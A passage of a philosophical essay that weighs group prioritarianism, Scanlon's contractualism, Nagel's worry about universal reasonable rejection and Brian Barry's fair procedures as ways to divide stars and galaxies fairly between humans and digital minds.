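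The division also depends heavily on what counts as a group. The theory reduces to an ordinary welfare theory such as total utilitarianism if everyone belongs to one group, and to a theory that gives priority to worse-off individuals if each individual is a separate group. With pigs as a third group, the logarithm would give humans, pigs and super-beneficiaries a third each. The theory's defence is that groups should reflect differences that help explain large gaps in welfare, and that we have to use our judgements about fair shares to draw them. That is sensible, but it means the theory can't settle a dispute between people who start with different judgements about fair shares.

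It can also favour someone who is already well off. Suppose a handful of royals live superbly and an enormous population has lives barely worth living. The population is so large that its total welfare may exceed the royals'. If the curve is steep enough, adding one moderately happy royal can count for more than doubling the welfare of everyone in the population. Under reasonable rejection, each member of the population has a complaint, but a royal who never exists does not.

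Group prioritarianism explains one common judgement better than contractualism does. Suppose a new shopping mall would give 1,000 people 1 extra point a year each but wipe out 100 polar bears that each have 5 points a year. The people would gain 1,000 points a year and the bears would lose 500, yet many would keep the bears. Group prioritarians can explain this by saying that polar bears are badly off as a group. Scanlon can say only that there may be serious reasons to save the bears that are not part of what people owe one another.

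### When several rules survive, or none does

In the example with 22 minds, many divisions of the spare 70 units could survive the test. H might get 20 units or 30, and perhaps neither H nor S would have a clearly sufficient reason to reject the result. More careful thought may not narrow the range, because there may be no fact about whether H's wish for independence is sufficient reason to deny S another 10,000 points.

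When several rules survive the test, one of them can still bind people once they widely accept it. Scanlon calls this the *Principle of Established Practices*, and limits it to practices that people need and that aren't unnecessarily burdensome or unfair. For example, communities can define privacy in different ways, but a reasonable definition binds people once it is in place.

A treaty on the stars could get its authority in this way. If it gave H 20 units and another fair treaty would have given H 30, H couldn't ignore the actual treaty just because the alternative would also have been fair. But a treaty that left H with nothing wouldn't become binding just because everyone had got used to it. The principle helps people choose among acceptable rules, so finders keepers would have to be acceptable before the principle could support it.

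Thomas Nagel worried about the opposite possibility in *Equality and Partiality* (1991), that in a very unequal world someone might be able to reasonably reject any given arrangement. The poor could reasonably refuse to wait for slow improvements, because they are so badly off now. The rich could reasonably refuse a sudden change that took away most of what their lives depend on.

This could happen after a shipwreck, if two people are in the water with one life vest between them. Each could object to a rule that let the other take it by force, since the loser would drown. But if a rule forbade them both to take it by force, both might drown, and it seems too much to ask either to accept that.

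Whether Nagel is right depends on what makes a rejection reasonable. If people must withdraw an objection whenever every alternative would burden someone else more, the rule whose strongest objection is weakest should survive, and if two rules tie, both should survive. The comparisons could still be circular, as they were with the three pills. Nagel's result holds only if some sacrifices are so great that a person may refuse them however much the refusal burdens others.

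That idea has some appeal when people have built their lives around what they hold, but much less for stars that nobody has reached. If a treaty gives only ten galaxies to a company that plans to own a thousand, it frustrates the company's plans without forcing anyone to leave home. After a million years of settlement, the same reduction could destroy whole societies, yet people without energy would still have an urgent reason to demand it. There may therefore be acceptable divisions now but none later, so delaying an agreement could make Nagel's problem worse.

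### Barry's turn to fair procedures

When principles don't settle a question, Barry leaves it to a fair political process. Cross reports that Barry thought justice was central to only a very small part of a modern legislature's work. For example, justice requires a society to provide health care and education, but leaves a good deal of room in how to organise them.

People may bring their ideals back in at this stage. Barry imagines a referendum on a dam that would wipe out a rare fish, the snail darter. An ecologist may campaign and vote against it because she thinks the fish should survive. If she loses, she can believe the result is bad without believing it is unjust. Barry thinks a utilitarian ecologist would be in a more awkward position. She would have to think the dam made things worse, because the fish would die out, and also better, because it satisfied more people.

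Paul Kelly replies that these beliefs belong to different levels. A utilitarian can support a voting system because it promotes welfare overall and still use her vote to save the fish. Cross sides with Barry, arguing that utilitarianism is itself a view about what is good, so the ecologist holds two conflicting conceptions of the good.

Preservers and fillers could settle some of their disagreements in the same way. Once everyone had enough and later minds had a secure reserve, people could vote on whether to leave a spare galaxy untouched. The losers wouldn't have to agree that the result was good. But people couldn't vote to take away H's 5 units, because Barry regarded the distribution of income and wealth as a question of justice.

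But his way of protecting that distribution may not be strong enough for H. He thought a constitution should contain principles that courts can apply, such as religious freedom, and that economic justice was unsuitable for courts. Taxes, inheritance and cash transfers were "the stuff of politics". In a society with an overwhelming digital majority, H's income would depend on a legislature that H could never control. A fixed floor of 5 units is simpler than a tax system, so courts might be able to enforce it. If they can, H has a good reason to reject a constitution that leaves it out.

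The philosopher Richard Arneson objected that Barry lets the followers of a popular ideal use the state to promote it whenever they win an election. But Barry wanted more than vote-counting. He wanted a process "in which arguments are weighed and the best argument wins", with real access for everyone and a willingness to listen to reasonable objections from anyone. That would help a small group with a good argument if the majority was willing to listen. It might not help humans much if digital minds found human arguments slow and simple.

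It also isn't clear what gives the procedure its authority. Andrew Williams, reviewing Barry in Times Higher Education, complains that Barry calls majority rule "intrinsically fair" when he should derive its fairness from the fact that nobody could reasonably reject it. This matters for dividing the stars because humans could lose every vote on the surplus for a million years. They would have to accept that if majority rule is fair in itself. But if it has to pass the test, they can object to being permanent losers and ask for something else, such as deciding some questions by lot or giving each group control over part of the surplus in turn.

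Later people could object even to a vote that was fair to everyone alive at the time, because some results are permanent. A later vote can transfer a star to a new owner, but it can't restore a galaxy whose energy people have already burned. Preservers therefore have a reason to ask for a larger majority before anyone uses up a spare galaxy. This reason doesn't depend on untouched galaxies being valuable in themselves, because later people have a personal interest in still having the choice. Fillers could answer that stars burn whether anyone uses them, so waiting also loses energy that later minds might have wanted.
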